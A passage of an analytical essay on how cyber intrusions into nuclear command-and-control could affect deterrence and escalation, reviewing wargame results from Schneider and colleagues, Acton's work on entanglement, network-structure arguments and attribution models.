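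The closest known parallel to the Livermore model is the reported American campaign against North Korean missiles. Lindsay cites a 2017 *New York Times* article by David Sanger and William Broad, which reported that the United States tried to manipulate data inside North Korea's missile systems. He says only that it "may have" done so, and describes the campaign as an effort to slow a weapons programme. Even a confirmed success would be limited evidence of how well such sabotage would work in a war. Engineers expect new missiles to fail in tests, so outsiders can't easily tell sabotage from bad engineering, and delaying a test programme is easier than stopping every missile a state fires in an emergency. Lindsay also mentions reports that Israel used cyber operations to disable Syrian air defences in its 2007 raid on a nuclear facility. That operation fits the claim that states use such access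 rather than threaten with it, but Syria had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

### How hard it is to get in

None of these cases shows an attacker with working access to another state's nuclear command. Lindsay writes that the difficulty of gaining remote access to NC3 and controlling it covertly "cannot be overstated". Nuclear designers can test a standard weapon on a range or simulate it with precise scientific models, whereas almost every cyber operation must be engineered for its particular target. The attacker first needs detailed intelligence about that target, sometimes from human spies.

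Schneider is more critical of the field as a whole, and writes that far too much of the literature rests on "unfounded hypotheses" about what hackers can do and how leaders would react. Her own analysis starts from the structure of the network. Modern warning systems draw on many different sensors, so an attacker would need a separate way into each type to blind them all, and if one sensor sends false data, the others can expose it. Cutting the power to a command centre is easier but has little lasting effect, because such facilities have generators and other backups. Tampering with components inside the weapons could disable a whole class of missiles at once, but the attacker would have to infiltrate the supply chain years in advance.

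Governments keep few command centres because they want tight control over who can order a launch. Losing these centres could disable the entire system, but they are also the hardest part of it to enter. Schneider expects that an attacker would need physical access to fibre-optic cables on the target's territory, or would have to intercept encrypted radio and satellite links from within their line of sight. AI may help attackers find more software flaws, but they would still need access to the machines to exploit them.

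Backups matter because even a modest risk of nuclear retaliation can deter an attack. Suppose a state can send launch orders over five independent channels, and an attacker has a 90 percent chance of blocking each one. The chance of blocking all five is about 59 percent, which leaves a chance of about 41 percent that at least one order gets through. If one does, the attacker may lose a city. Lindsay lists redundant communications, varied equipment and close monitoring of networks among the defences, though varied equipment is harder to integrate and redundancy is expensive.

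The channels may not be independent in practice, since they can share a component or a supplier. Gartzke and Lindsay add that American NC3 may be a hard target while the systems of newer nuclear states are easier to enter. They cite past faults, such as a training tape loaded by mistake into a live warning system, as evidence of what is technically possible. But operators discovered those errors and recovered. An attacker would have to cause a failure at the right time and prevent the operators from noticing or recovering.

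### Doubt on both sides

In the worked example, the attacker was sure that its access would work and the target was sure that nothing was wrong. To allow for uncertainty, let a be the attacker's confidence that its exploit will work, and let s be the probability that the target gives to a working exploit in its NC3. The attacker then estimates its chance of winning at 0.5 + 0.4a, while the target estimates the attacker's chance at 0.5 + 0.4s. With a prize of 100 and costs of 10 each, a bargain exists unless a − s is greater than 0.5.

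So the two sides can still settle if the target suspects nothing and the attacker thinks its exploit has an even chance of working, or if the attacker is certain and the target thinks there is an even chance that someone has compromised its command system. War is unavoidable in this example only if the attacker is much more confident than the target is suspicious. In reality the required confidence may be far higher, because an attacker who wrongly expects to disarm a nuclear state would suffer far more than the loss of 10 assumed here.

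Gartzke and Lindsay accept that nuclear states will come to suspect that their systems have been compromised, and that this suspicion could make them more careful. They still expect states whose systems really are compromised to underestimate the problem. A paper from the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA) is more optimistic about American policy. It argues that the United States can openly assume that hostile actors will get into its NC3 and still keep a credible, if imperfect, deterrent. A government that plans on this assumption will build more backups and rely less on any single system, which both reduce an opponent's hidden advantage.

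Attackers may not be as cautious as this suggests. The people who built an exploit have reasons to present it as reliable, and leaders may not understand its limits. In a wargame that Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer ran with 580 players, overconfidence in an exploit led to more dangerous behaviour than fear of being vulnerable did. Misplaced confidence in an exploit is enough to prevent a bargain.

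### Access that survives disclosure

The cyber commitment problem is also weaker when the target cannot repair its systems quickly. Gartzke and Lindsay acknowledge that an attacker might have several ways in, or might have hidden devices in hard-to-reach hardware. Ransomware criminals tell a company that they have encrypted its files, and the threat still works if paying the ransom is cheaper than rebuilding the system. Similarly, a state with access that the target cannot quickly remove could reveal it during a crisis and demand concessions.

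In the worked example, the attacker expects 80 if it stays silent and fights. Suppose it instead discloses the intrusion, and the target's repairs reduce the attacker's chance of winning to 0.8 rather than 0.5. The target would then concede up to 90, and both sides could do better than war. Disclosure can benefit the attacker as long as its chance of winning stays above 0.7, meaning that more than half of its original advantage survives. The attacker would also need a concession that the target cannot take back after the repairs. Territory or the removal of weapons might qualify, but a promise about future behaviour would not.

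States can sometimes reveal what a capability can do without revealing how it works. Gartzke and Lindsay say that during the Cold War the United States let the Soviet Union know that American forces could sink its missile submarines and strike its mobile launchers, and showed some of their electronic warfare capabilities, while protecting the details that the Soviet Union would have needed to counter them. This gave both sides a clearer view of the military balance. Commanders who learn that an enemy is tracking their submarines can't make them untraceable overnight, but a network administrator who learns of an intrusion can disconnect a machine within minutes. A comparable demonstration is therefore likely to work in cyberspace only when the intruder controls something that the target has to keep running.

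## What players did when nuclear command could be hacked

No state is known to have gained working access to a rival's NC3, so claims about what leaders would do if they had such access, or learned that a rival had it, depend on assumptions about how people behave under pressure. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) tested some of these assumptions with 580 players in the International Crisis Wargame. Players who learned that a rival could disable their nuclear command mostly became more cautious. Players who could disable the rival's command became more aggressive, and only teams with this ability used nuclear weapons.

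### Two equal states and four conditions

Each team of four to six people played the national security cabinet of a fictional country, Our State. Its neighbour, Other State, had equal military forces, including a nuclear triad. The two countries disputed the Gray Region, a semi-autonomous part of Our State where many people shared Other State's ethnicity. In the first scenario, Other State stirs up an uprising there, declares the region its own and threatens to defend it by any means, "including the nuclear option". In the second, Other State has invaded Our State and mobilised its nuclear forces, and is considering using them first.

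The first scenario had 115 teams and the second had 97. Playing both took about three hours. In each scenario, a team chose from sixteen actions and described its strategy and aims in its own words. Each player then answered a survey individually.

Schneider and colleagues randomly assigned each team to one of four conditions: an exploit only, a vulnerability only, both, or neither. The conditions differed only in the wording of two handouts, one on whether Our State had an exploit against Other State's NC3 and one on whether Other State had an exploit against Our State's. Our State's exploit was highly likely to succeed and would stop Other State from launching nuclear weapons for an unknown length of time. The attack would be fairly covert, though Other State might eventually trace it, and nobody knew how long the access would last. The vulnerability handout described Other State's exploit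 in almost the same words and added that it was unclear how to fix the weakness.

The game compared three hypotheses about new technology and nuclear war. The most common view in the literature is that vulnerability makes a state afraid of losing its second strike. Vulnerable teams should be the most likely to use nuclear weapons early, put them on alert, or predelegate the authority to launch them. A more optimistic hypothesis is that uncertainty makes people careful, so vulnerable teams should use nuclear weapons less often and leave the rival's NC3 alone. The third hypothesis is that the danger comes from misplaced certainty, so teams with an exploit should use it, add other attacks on the rival's nuclear forces, and be the most likely to use nuclear weapons themselves.

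### What teams did with an exploit

Most teams tried to avoid nuclear war whatever their handouts said. In the first scenario, they relied mainly on diplomacy, sanctions and defensive troop movements. A third put nuclear forces on alert, but none used them. In the second scenario, 85 percent planned air attacks and 81 percent went on nuclear alert. Only 37 percent planned a counter-invasion, and only nine teams (9 percent) used nuclear weapons.

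| Condition | Nuclear alert, first scenario | Used an exploit, first scenario | Used an exploit, second scenario | Used nuclear weapons, second scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 41% | 45% | 82% | 21% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | About half the exploit-only rate | 92% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | – | Just over 30% of all teams without an exploit wrote one in | 0% |
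| Neither | 28% | – | (same figure) | 0% |

The nuclear percentages correspond to about five teams with only an exploit and three with both an exploit and a vulnerability, for a total of eight, one fewer than the published nine. Even with eight cases, the link to exploits is hard to attribute to chance. If having an exploit made no difference, all eight would come from the roughly 50 teams that had one only about 0.4 percent of the time. The gap between 21 and 11 percent is much more likely to be chance. With so few cases, a gap at least that large in the same direction would appear by chance more than a quarter of the time.

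The alert figures are also weaker evidence than they look. In the first scenario, 22 teams with an exploit and 16 without one went on alert, and a gap of that size would occur by chance about one time in five. In the second scenario, almost 90 percent of the teams with an exploit went on alert, which implies that about three-quarters of the others did too. Teams with only a vulnerability were the least likely to go on alert.

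Schneider and colleagues give a plausible reason for the higher rate. Teams with an exploit planned bolder attacks and wanted their own nuclear forces ready in case Other State retaliated. In the second scenario, 43 teams described a counterforce campaign in their written plans. Twenty of them planned a cyberattack on NC3 to impair Other State's ability to launch, and another 19 combined a cyberattack with air strikes, special forces or other attacks. The other four planned no hacking, and none of them had received an exploit. One team with an exploit wanted to cut off Other State's nuclear command, destroy its nuclear weapons with conventional strikes, retake the lost territory and force a surrender.

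In another plan, the team would attack Other State's NC3, tell Other State that it had done so, and give it three hours to withdraw or face a nuclear attack. This resembles the brief opportunity for coercion that Gartzke and Lindsay described. Using the exploit before revealing it avoided the cyber commitment problem, but committed the team to a nuclear threat with a deadline.

Players who used the exploit most often said in the survey that they wanted to limit Other State's ability to launch a nuclear attack. Many also considered hacking less escalatory than an air strike because it was covert and Other State might not trace it. This judgment is worrying because Other State might take an attack on its nuclear command as a sign that a nuclear strike was about to follow. A minority saw this danger. One team with both an exploit and a vulnerability left Other State's command working "to avoid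 unintended effects".

Being vulnerable discouraged teams from using an exploit only while the crisis was mild. In the first scenario, teams that had both an exploit and a vulnerability used the exploit about half as often as teams that had only an exploit. In the second, nearly all the teams with both used it, and some said they did so because they were vulnerable. One team assumed that Other State had already compromised its NC3 and attacked Other State's command "to buy time". Two states that can each disable the other's nuclear command may therefore both hold back in an ordinary dispute but rush to attack when war seems close.

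Schneider and colleagues attribute much of this behaviour to overconfidence. But the handout said that the exploit would probably work, so teams that used it were partly just believing their briefing. The better evidence for overconfidence is that players treated two nearly identical handouts so differently. Many vulnerable teams planned to patch the weakness or show that their system could withstand an attack, although their handout said it was unclear how to fix the problem. And just over 30 percent of the teams without an exploit added one to their plans in the second scenario, often as the centrepiece. Their handout had said that they had no access to Other State's NC3, so these players were relying on their own beliefs about what hackers can do.

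In *The Balance of Control and Vulnerability* (2026), a Texas National Security Review podcast interview, Schneider says she had expected uncertainty to be the main route to war and was baffled when it slowed players down. She now worries more about nuclear networks with only a few important nodes, because an attacker can be confident of disabling them. She also suspects that AI could make overconfidence worse. Current AI systems tend to make users trust their outputs, so an intruder who corrupted the data could leave an officer certain of something false. The wargame did not test this idea, since it included no AI system.

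### Restraint among the vulnerable

No team's response plan gave fear of a cyber vulnerability as a reason for using nuclear weapons. In the teams that had only a vulnerability, about 60 percent of players in the first scenario and 48 percent in the second said it had made them more restrained about using nuclear weapons. Some thought their weapons might not work. One player doubted whether "our nuclear deterrence was real", and another team wrote that it had to avoid nuclear war because Other State could get into its command system but it could not get into Other State's.

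This counts against the prediction that a state will fire its nuclear weapons as soon as it learns it might lose them. It also fits Soper's game-theoretic result that a known imbalance can prevent a war because the weaker side gives way. But a cautious state is not necessarily safe, because a government that doubts its own deterrent may accept demands it would otherwise have refused, and a rival that notices may demand more.

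The survey is a fairly crude measure of why players held back. According to the Hoover Institution's *Group 1 Questions (NC3 Access/Vulnerabilities)*, players could choose any number of effects from a list, such as an incentive to use nuclear force or an incentive not to. The list may have suggested reasons that players had not considered during the game. This is less of a concern with the written plans, which also contain no case of nuclear use out of fear.

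The game also left out the situation that Gartzke and Lindsay consider most dangerous, in which a state doesn't know its NC3 is compromised. Every team with a vulnerability had read about it before deciding. The finding about restraint therefore applies to governments that have discovered an intrusion or strongly suspect one.

### Predelegation and automatic retaliation

Some vulnerable teams protected their second strike by predelegating the launch decision to lower commanders or by automating it. Their nuclear forces could then launch without an order, so Other State would gain nothing by stopping an order from reaching them. Both measures could make an accidental nuclear war more likely.

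In the first scenario, while the crisis was still mild, one team with both an exploit and a vulnerability separated part of its nuclear force from the NC3 network and authorised lower-level commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons against either a nuclear attack or a successful attack on NC3. It planned to tell Other State this, presumably to discourage that state from using its exploit. A team with only a vulnerability planned to emphasise "dead hand orders", a phrase that recalls the Soviet Union's semi-automatic Perimeter system. Another wanted to disable its own NC3 so that its forces would operate at "an autonomous level".

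The most extreme plan also came from a team with only a vulnerability. The team planned to announce that every nuclear site, including the submarines, had automatic authority to retaliate if Other State used nuclear weapons or if Our State lost the war. Under the second condition, a conventional defeat would lead to a nuclear attack, and a person or a machine would have to judge when the war was lost.

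These plans link cyber weakness to the loss of human control. A government that fears hackers could stop requiring a launch order that they might block, but that requirement also gives it a chance to stop a mistaken launch. Under the first team's scheme, a commander who lost contact with the capital would have to decide whether the cause was a cyberattack, a power failure or an equipment fault, and would be authorised to start a nuclear war if they decided it was a cyberattack. Other State could trigger that authorisation by interrupting communications for only an hour, even if it regarded this as a mild alternative to bombing.

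The evidence on predelegation and automation is weaker than the evidence on exploits. Schneider and colleagues write that many teams turned to these measures, but they support this with quotations and do not give a rate for each condition, so it is unclear how much more often vulnerable teams did so than others. The quotations do show that several groups arrived at the idea independently, and at least one player wrote in a survey that the vulnerability encouraged "devolution and autonomy of nuclear command". The same player mentioned a return to analogue equipment, which would reduce exposure to hacking without giving up control over launch.

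Some of these teams also hoped that automatic retaliation would frighten Other State. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, tested a related idea in three survey experiments in the United Kingdom. They described a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030, in which Russia threatens to use nuclear weapons if NATO strikes its forces there. In one version, President Putin decides whether to launch, and in the other, an AI system launches automatically when it detects a NATO attack.

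In the first experiment, with 800 members of the public, people who read about the automated system put the chance of Russian nuclear use about 12 percentage points higher than people who read that Putin would decide. Twenty percent of the first group strongly opposed a NATO strike, compared with 10.9 percent of the second. A second public experiment, with about 1,060 people and milder wording, again found that automation made the threat more believable, but found no statistically significant effect on support for a strike. By contrast, 117 Members of Parliament put the chance of nuclear use at about 39 percent in both versions, but were about nine points less likely to support a strike when the threat was automated.

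So automatic retaliation may have some of the deterrent effect that the vulnerable teams wanted, although the results are inconsistent. Schwartz and Horowitz told respondents that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was on. In a real crisis, convincing a rival of this would be a major difficulty, because the rival might think the government was bluffing. They also studied a threat made to protect a conquest, whereas the wargame teams wanted to make sure they could retaliate.

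A later wargame suggests that players do not generally like giving control to machines. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) compares how experts and language models played the game, which involved an AI-enabled weapon in a crisis between the United States and China. Schneider told the Hoover Institution that the human players, about 300 by then, tended to distrust the AI and preferred to keep some human oversight, even if this reduced effectiveness. People may accept automation more readily when they fear losing the ability to retaliate at all, but the two games differ in too many ways to confirm this.

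### How far the results carry over to real crises

The designers deliberately made the exploit more powerful than a real one would probably be. They acknowledge that such a capability is unlikely unless a state has built a highly centralised NC3 with very few backups. Earlier research had found that cyber operations rarely change behaviour, so if the exploit had no effect, the designers wanted to be able to say that even an extreme capability made no difference.

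This choice strengthens the finding about fear but weakens the one about aggression. If fear did not lead teams to use nuclear weapons when their vulnerability was severe, it probably would not when the vulnerability was milder. But the aggressive plans may have depended on a handout that gave the exploit a high probability of success. Teams might have made far fewer such plans if the exploit had even odds of working, and the game did not vary the odds. That some teams invented their own exploits suggests the effect does not depend entirely on the handout. In *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, Schneider argues that a network with many nodes and pathways would make attackers less certain of success and so less likely to strike. This follows from her interpretation of the wargame, but she and her colleagues have not used the game to test it.

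The small number of teams also complicates the results on alerts. Each condition had between 20 and 30 teams in the second scenario, drawn from very different groups of people, and random assignment did not spread the conditions evenly within each group. In Argentina, where most players were naval officers, eight of the twelve teams had an exploit and only one had a vulnerability alone. Argentine teams were also unusually quick to go on alert, with seven doing so in the first scenario and all twelve in the second. Some of the apparent effect of the exploit on alerts may therefore come from which teams happened to receive it.

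More than half of the players were senior professionals with at least fifteen years of experience. Others included students, business people and technologists from Silicon Valley. Only about 16 percent of players considered themselves nuclear experts and 15 percent cyber experts. Experts did not make their teams noticeably more careful. In the second scenario, 6 of the 48 teams with a nuclear expert used nuclear weapons, compared with 3 of the 49 without one. Teams with a nuclear expert used an exploit in 28 cases and the others in 32. These comparisons do not adjust for the four conditions, and one expert in a team of five may have had little influence. Schneider told the Hoover Institution that expertise generally matters less in games about broad strategy than in technical or tactical ones. She did notice that South American officers were more willing than NATO players to attack nuclear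 forces early, possibly because they had spent less time discussing nuclear stability.

Other research suggests that a mixed group of players distorts some results more than others. In *Elite-Public Gaps on Nuclear Weapons*, Logan (2025) attributes the difference between elite and public attitudes to the public knowing little about nuclear weapons and giving them little importance. Schwartz and Horowitz cite an analysis of 162 paired experiments in which elites and the public usually responded to experimental changes in the same way, though their initial support for nuclear use can differ. The contrast between teams with and without an exploit is therefore more likely to hold for real cabinets than the overall figure of 9 percent.

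The lack of a live opponent is a more serious limitation. Other State followed a script, nobody decided whether the teams' attacks succeeded, and what a team did in the first scenario did not affect the second. In *Wargames as Data*, Reddie, Booth and colleagues (2023) argue that this design makes teams easy to compare but weakens the consequences of their decisions, so players may care less about what they decide. Schneider and colleagues reply that many teams wrote plans for how Other State might respond, and that some saved their exploit for later, as if the game would continue. They also found that 97.5 percent of players in an online version answered questions about the scenario correctly, compared with 73 percent of people who read the same material in a survey. This shows that players were paying attention, but not that they feared retaliation as a real leader would.

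Because the opponent was scripted, the game also never set the two most dangerous kinds of plan against each other. Most teams with an exploit used it in the second scenario, many because they thought it carried little risk of escalation. In the first scenario, one vulnerable team had authorised nuclear retaliation for a successful attack on its NC3. If that team had faced an opponent who used an exploit, a cyberattack intended to prevent nuclear war could have started one. The game shows that players can choose either plan, but not how often opposing sides would choose this combination or whether either would back down after a warning.

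No independent team appears to have repeated the experiment, although Schneider and colleagues have published their data and the Hoover Institution offers the game materials to anyone who wants to run it. The nearest outside evidence comes from games and surveys by Reddie and colleagues, which suggested that players may be less willing to make a threat if it could reveal a cyber capability. That result is preliminary and concerns threats, not the use of an exploit. Schneider's group also ran a follow-up game with more than 200 players on how the structure of early-warning networks affects stability. The group was still writing up the results when Schneider described the game to the Hoover Institution.

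## How a limited cyber intrusion can lead to nuclear escalation

Players in the 580-person wargame learned from a handout what the enemy's exploit was for. A government that finds an intruder in a military network usually has to guess whether the intruder is copying documents, preparing to weaken conventional air defences or preparing a nuclear first strike, because the code can look much the same in each case. A wrong guess could start a nuclear war that neither side wanted.

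In *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, Schneider distinguishes deliberate escalation, inadvertent escalation and accidents. In deliberate escalation, leaders use nuclear weapons as part of a plan, for example to avoid losing a conventional war or to frighten an enemy into retreating. In inadvertent escalation, leaders also choose to use nuclear weapons, but without such a plan. In an accident, a safety mechanism fails or a crew misunderstands an order, and nobody with the authority to start a nuclear war has decided to do so. An attacker who disables NC3 to clear the way for a first strike is escalating deliberately, but an intruder with much more limited aims can set off inadvertent escalation.

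### Systems with two jobs

In a purely conventional war, a state has good reason to attack equipment that its enemy also needs for nuclear deterrence. James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace set out this argument about entanglement in *Escalation through Entanglement* (2018) and applied it to hacking in *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* (2020). American early-warning satellites and radars, for example, would detect a nuclear attack, but they also trigger defences against conventional ballistic missiles. China's DF-26 missile can reportedly carry nuclear or conventional warheads, and every nuclear-armed state except the United Kingdom has some delivery system that can do the same.

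Acton (2019), in *For Better or for Worse*, calls these "incidental attacks" and expects them to become more likely. Cost-cutting after the Cold War removed backups from the American network, and the United States, Russia and China are all developing plans for conventional war that include attacks on command systems. New weapons also increase the risk, because warning satellites are probably the best existing way to detect the launch of a long-range hypersonic glider. If the United States deploys conventional gliders, it will have a reason to disable Russian warning satellites in a conventional war, whereas previously those satellites were used only to detect nuclear attack.

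Acton, Li and Zhao (2018) explain in *Reducing the Risks from Nuclear Entanglement* why governments may not want to separate their nuclear and conventional systems. Separation would be expensive for Russia, and China might lose some protection, because an enemy who cannot tell Chinese nuclear missiles from conventional ones has a reason not to attack either. Entanglement may therefore prevent some conventional attacks while making those that still occur more dangerous.

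### From a data centre to a nuclear alert

Suppose two nuclear-armed states are fighting a conventional war. One has satellites that detect missile launches and a data centre on the ground that turns their signals into tracks to guide its interceptors. The other state hacks into the data centre to help its conventional missiles get through. The same centre would also warn the first state of a nuclear attack.

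A victim that finds an intruder's code has to work out what it does, and Acton points out that this can take longer than leaders have in a crisis. Even proof that the code only copies data would not rule out an attack, because the intruder could use the same flaw to install destructive code. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020), a study of a possible crisis between the United States and China, describes the same difficulty. Operators who want the option of a later attack must first enter the network and learn how it works, which is also what spies do.

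A cyber intrusion can be alarming even when the target state correctly identifies it as spying. A state that finds a spy in its command network knows that at least some of its defences have failed and that the enemy may have learned where its missile launchers are. By contrast, it rarely learns whether camouflage has hidden those launchers from satellites.

The victim then has to judge why the attacker was there, and Acton describes several ways it could reach a dangerous conclusion. A state that doubts its second strike, as China and Russia do, may fear that the enemy is about to disarm it, a problem known as crisis instability. The United States is more confident that its forces would survive, but it might take an attack on its warning system as a sign that nuclear missiles were about to follow, which Acton calls misinterpreted warning. It might also fear being unable to limit the damage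 of a nuclear war later in the conflict. American plans for doing so depend on sensors and communications good enough to find mobile missiles, so a government that was losing these systems might feel that it had to act while it still could. Acton calls this the damage-limitation window.

These fears would more probably lead the victim to disperse its mobile missiles, put bombers on alert or threaten nuclear use than to launch immediately. But the attacker thinks it has done something minor, so it sees no obvious cause for the nuclear preparations and may respond with its own. Acton and colleagues expect this problem even with China, which has pledged never to use nuclear weapons first, because American officials doubt the pledge.

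An invented calculation shows how much depends on the victim's reasoning. Before the intrusion, the victim sees a 1 percent chance that the attacker is preparing a nuclear strike. An attacker preparing one would break into the data centre 90 percent of the time. Because the centre also guides conventional defences, an attacker with no nuclear plans would break in 30 percent of the time. By Bayes' rule, finding the intruder raises the chance of a coming nuclear strike to

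(0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.3) ≈ 3 percent.

If the centre handled only nuclear warning, an attacker with no nuclear plans would have little reason to enter it. If such an attacker entered it 2 percent of the time, the same discovery would raise the chance to about 31 percent.

Entanglement therefore makes an intrusion more likely but weaker evidence of a coming nuclear attack. A victim that remembers the intrusion may have a conventional aim should become only slightly more worried, whereas one that forgets this will overestimate the risk of nuclear attack about tenfold. This supports Acton's simplest recommendation, to teach civilian and military leaders before a war that attacks on shared systems may have conventional aims. Such teaching would not remove the danger, since a 3 percent chance of nuclear attack is enough to make a government disperse its missiles.

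### Stray malware and false suspicion

An attacker may enter a shared system by accident, because malware can spread from a conventional network to a nuclear one. Acton thinks such side effects are much harder to predict than those of bombs. Planners can estimate how likely a bomb is to hit the building next to its target. To make a similar estimate for malware, they need to know everything the target network connects to, and they usually cannot test the malware on the real network without revealing it. Physically isolating a network reduces the risk of spread but does not eliminate it.

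Russian specialists disagree about how exposed their country's nuclear forces are to cyberattack. According to a chapter published by the Carnegie Moscow Center (2017), nuclear command systems are probably safe from hacking because they are isolated and well protected, but the radio links to early-warning satellites are more vulnerable. Acton quotes another Russian scholar who said in 2016 that cyber weapons were probably the most dangerous of the new non-nuclear threats because they could paralyse the whole command system.

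Such disagreement matters because fear alone can cause a false alarm. If a government believes its rival can hack its NC3 without leaving a trace, finding no evidence of an intrusion will not reassure it. If a worn-out component fails during a crisis, operators who would otherwise get the blame may be tempted to suspect a cyberattack. A false warning of incoming missiles is disproved when none arrive, but a mistaken suspicion of hidden malware could last as long as the crisis.

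### Hubs, links and trusted data

The harm one intrusion can do depends partly on the structure of the network, which Schneider considers the neglected part of the debate. She describes a nuclear force as a set of nodes, such as sensors, data centres and command posts, joined by communication links. A hub is a node with many links. Percolation theory, a branch of mathematics, describes how such a network breaks up as nodes fail. A well-connected network can lose many nodes before it reaches a critical threshold and breaks into disconnected parts.

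In the simplest model, links join nodes at random and each node has k links on average. Most of the surviving nodes can stay connected until random failures have removed about 1 − 1/k of all nodes. This threshold is 75 percent with four links per node and about 33 percent with one and a half.

An attacker, however, would choose its targets. Suppose nine stations exchange warnings. In a hub network, eight of them link only to the ninth, a central data centre, which takes eight links. In a dense network, the stations form a ring and each links to the two nearest stations on each side, which takes 18 links.

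| | Hub network | Dense network |
|---|---|---|
| Links to build and protect | 8 | 18 |
| Stations an attacker must disable to split the network | 1 | 4 |
| Chance of success if each break-in works 30 percent of the time | 30% | 0.8% |

The last row assumes that the attacker tries only the minimum number of stations and that the break-ins are independent. Even if the owner of a hub network concentrated its defences on the centre and reduced the chance of a successful break-in there to 5 percent, the hub network would still be about six times as likely to fail as the dense one. The dense network's advantage would shrink if all nine stations ran the same software, because one exploit might then work on all of them.

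Schneider's example of resilience is the internet, which can lose many nodes at random and still work. But in 2000, the physicists Réka Albert, Hawoong Jeong and Albert-László Barabási showed that networks like the internet survive random failures because a few hubs hold them together, and that they break up quickly when someone attacks those hubs. Tolerance of random faults is therefore poor evidence that a nuclear network would survive a deliberate attack.

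She combines the shape of a network with entanglement to predict which kind of nuclear use is most likely.

| | A few large hubs, few pathways | Many small nodes, many pathways |
|---|---|---|
| Shared with conventional forces | Inadvertent escalation | Accident |
| Separate from conventional forces | Deliberate escalation | Most resilient, but slowest and most expensive |

A separate network with a few hubs tempts an attacker to strike first, because the attacker knows what it is hitting and can expect lasting damage. If conventional forces share the hubs, an enemy may attack them in a conventional war and unintentionally cripple nuclear command. A shared network with many small nodes is harder to cripple, but its complexity makes faults and misunderstandings more likely.

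Real forces do not fit neatly into one cell of the table. During the Cold War, American missile warning relied on a few satellites that did little else. Today's more numerous sensors also serve conventional forces and send their data to a small number of processing centres. Command centres are few by design. Schneider derives the table's hypotheses from network theory and does not test them against cases.

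Schneider concludes that the most dangerous cyberattacks are those that corrupt data people trust. Unlike a disabled sensor or a power cut, false data can mislead leaders while everything appears to be working. Attackers may also find it easier to deliver, since new techniques can insert code through radio signals. Once operators discover one false reading, they may stop believing the rest, including those showing that no attack is under way. She expects corrupted data to be most dangerous when forces are already on alert or when leaders have predelegated authority to launch.

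Schneider's ranking mixes likelihood with severity. She calls attacks on data the most likely "and therefore most dangerous", but elsewhere says that the command centres are the most dangerous vulnerabilities, although they are the hardest to reach. Both statements make sense if the first refers to overall risk and the second to the harm from a successful attack. She also notes that people have so far been very cautious about nuclear false alarms. Confusion about data might therefore make officers wait instead of launching, but no one has measured which response is more likely.

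### Blaming the wrong state

A victim that understands an intrusion may still blame the wrong government for it. Cold War strategists sometimes feared that China would fire a nuclear missile at one superpower so that it would blame the other. Acton calls this fear absurd, because China would also have suffered from the resulting war. But he thinks cyber operations could produce a similar result by mistake. China, Russia and North Korea all have reasons to enter American nuclear networks in peacetime. If the United States found Chinese code there during a confrontation with Russia, it might have to act before it knew whose code it was.

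Something like this happened in February 1998, when the United States discovered, while preparing to bomb Iraq, that someone had hacked its military networks. According to Acton, officials assumed that Iraq was responsible. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) adds that the attacks appeared to come from Abu Dhabi and that the United States sent a strike team there. The hackers turned out to be teenagers. The case shows that a crisis can lead a government to suspect its current enemy, but Iraq had no nuclear weapons and the hackers had not entered nuclear command systems.

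An outsider could also cause such a mistake deliberately. American authorities say that Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses when it attacked the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics. To provoke two nuclear states, an outsider would have to enter one state's nuclear network and leave convincing evidence that the other was responsible. This is much harder than disrupting a sports event, and an outsider with its own territory would risk retaliation if investigators identified it.

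Baliga and colleagues study the problem with a formal model in which one defender faces several possible attackers. The defender sees imperfect evidence of whether an attack took place and who carried it out. Its payoff from retaliating is y, minus 1 if the target is innocent, so it retaliates only when it thinks the target is guilty with probability greater than 1 − y. The attackers know this rule. The main finding is that when one attacker becomes more aggressive, the others do too, because the defender is then less likely to suspect them.

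Suppose y is 0.3, so the defender must be more than 70 percent sure who attacked before retaliating. States A and B are equally likely to attack, and the evidence points to the guilty state three times out of four. If it points to B, the defender is 75 percent sure that B is guilty and retaliates. If A instead attacks three times as often as B, the same evidence means only a 50 percent chance that B is guilty, because many of the attacks that look like B's are really A's. B can then attack without fear of punishment, even though the defender's investigators are as good as before.

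Detecting more attacks can weaken deterrence. In one of the paper's examples, Iran retaliates only when it is more than 75 percent sure who attacked, and it misses a third of Israeli attacks. Israel attacks at 80 percent of its opportunities and Saudi Arabia at half of its own. Iran then learns to detect every Israeli attack, but a third of them appear to come from Saudi Arabia. Iran is now never sure enough to retaliate against either country, so both attack whenever they can. In the model, reducing false alarms always improves deterrence, and so does detecting more attacks whose perpetrators are easy to identify.

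Baliga and colleagues also find that giving the defender a more destructive way to retaliate never weakens deterrence, which they see as some support for threatening a nuclear response to a cyberattack. The result does not carry over easily to a nuclear crisis, because the model assumes that the defender's loss from punishing an innocent state is fixed and that this state does not retaliate. A wrongly accused nuclear state might. Even within the model, the threat has limited value, because attackers have little to fear if they know that the evidence will rarely be clear enough for the defender to act. If the defender would lose 100 times as much by punishing the wrong state as it would gain by punishing the right one, it must be more than 99 percent sure before it retaliates.

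### Nuclear threats in answer to non-nuclear attacks

Several governments make such threats anyway. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review said that the United States might consider using nuclear weapons after "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks", including attacks on nuclear forces, their command and control, and warning systems. Baliga and colleagues take this to cover devastating cyberattacks. The 2022 review said more generally that nuclear weapons deter nuclear attacks and a narrow range of other attacks with strategic effects.

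In August 2026, the Pentagon was revising its guidance on how to use nuclear weapons, to give the president more options in a regional war. According to Newsbomb's summary of a *Washington Times* story, the details are classified, but Elbridge Colby, the under secretary for policy, said this was not a broad review like the one in 2022. The declared policy on when the United States would use nuclear weapons had not changed.

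Russia's published nuclear deterrence policy, which Vladimir Putin revised in November 2024, allows nuclear use if an enemy acts against critical state or military facilities whose loss would disrupt a nuclear response. The 2020 version had much the same clause. Neither version limits the clause to attacks with bombs and missiles, so a cyber operation could qualify.

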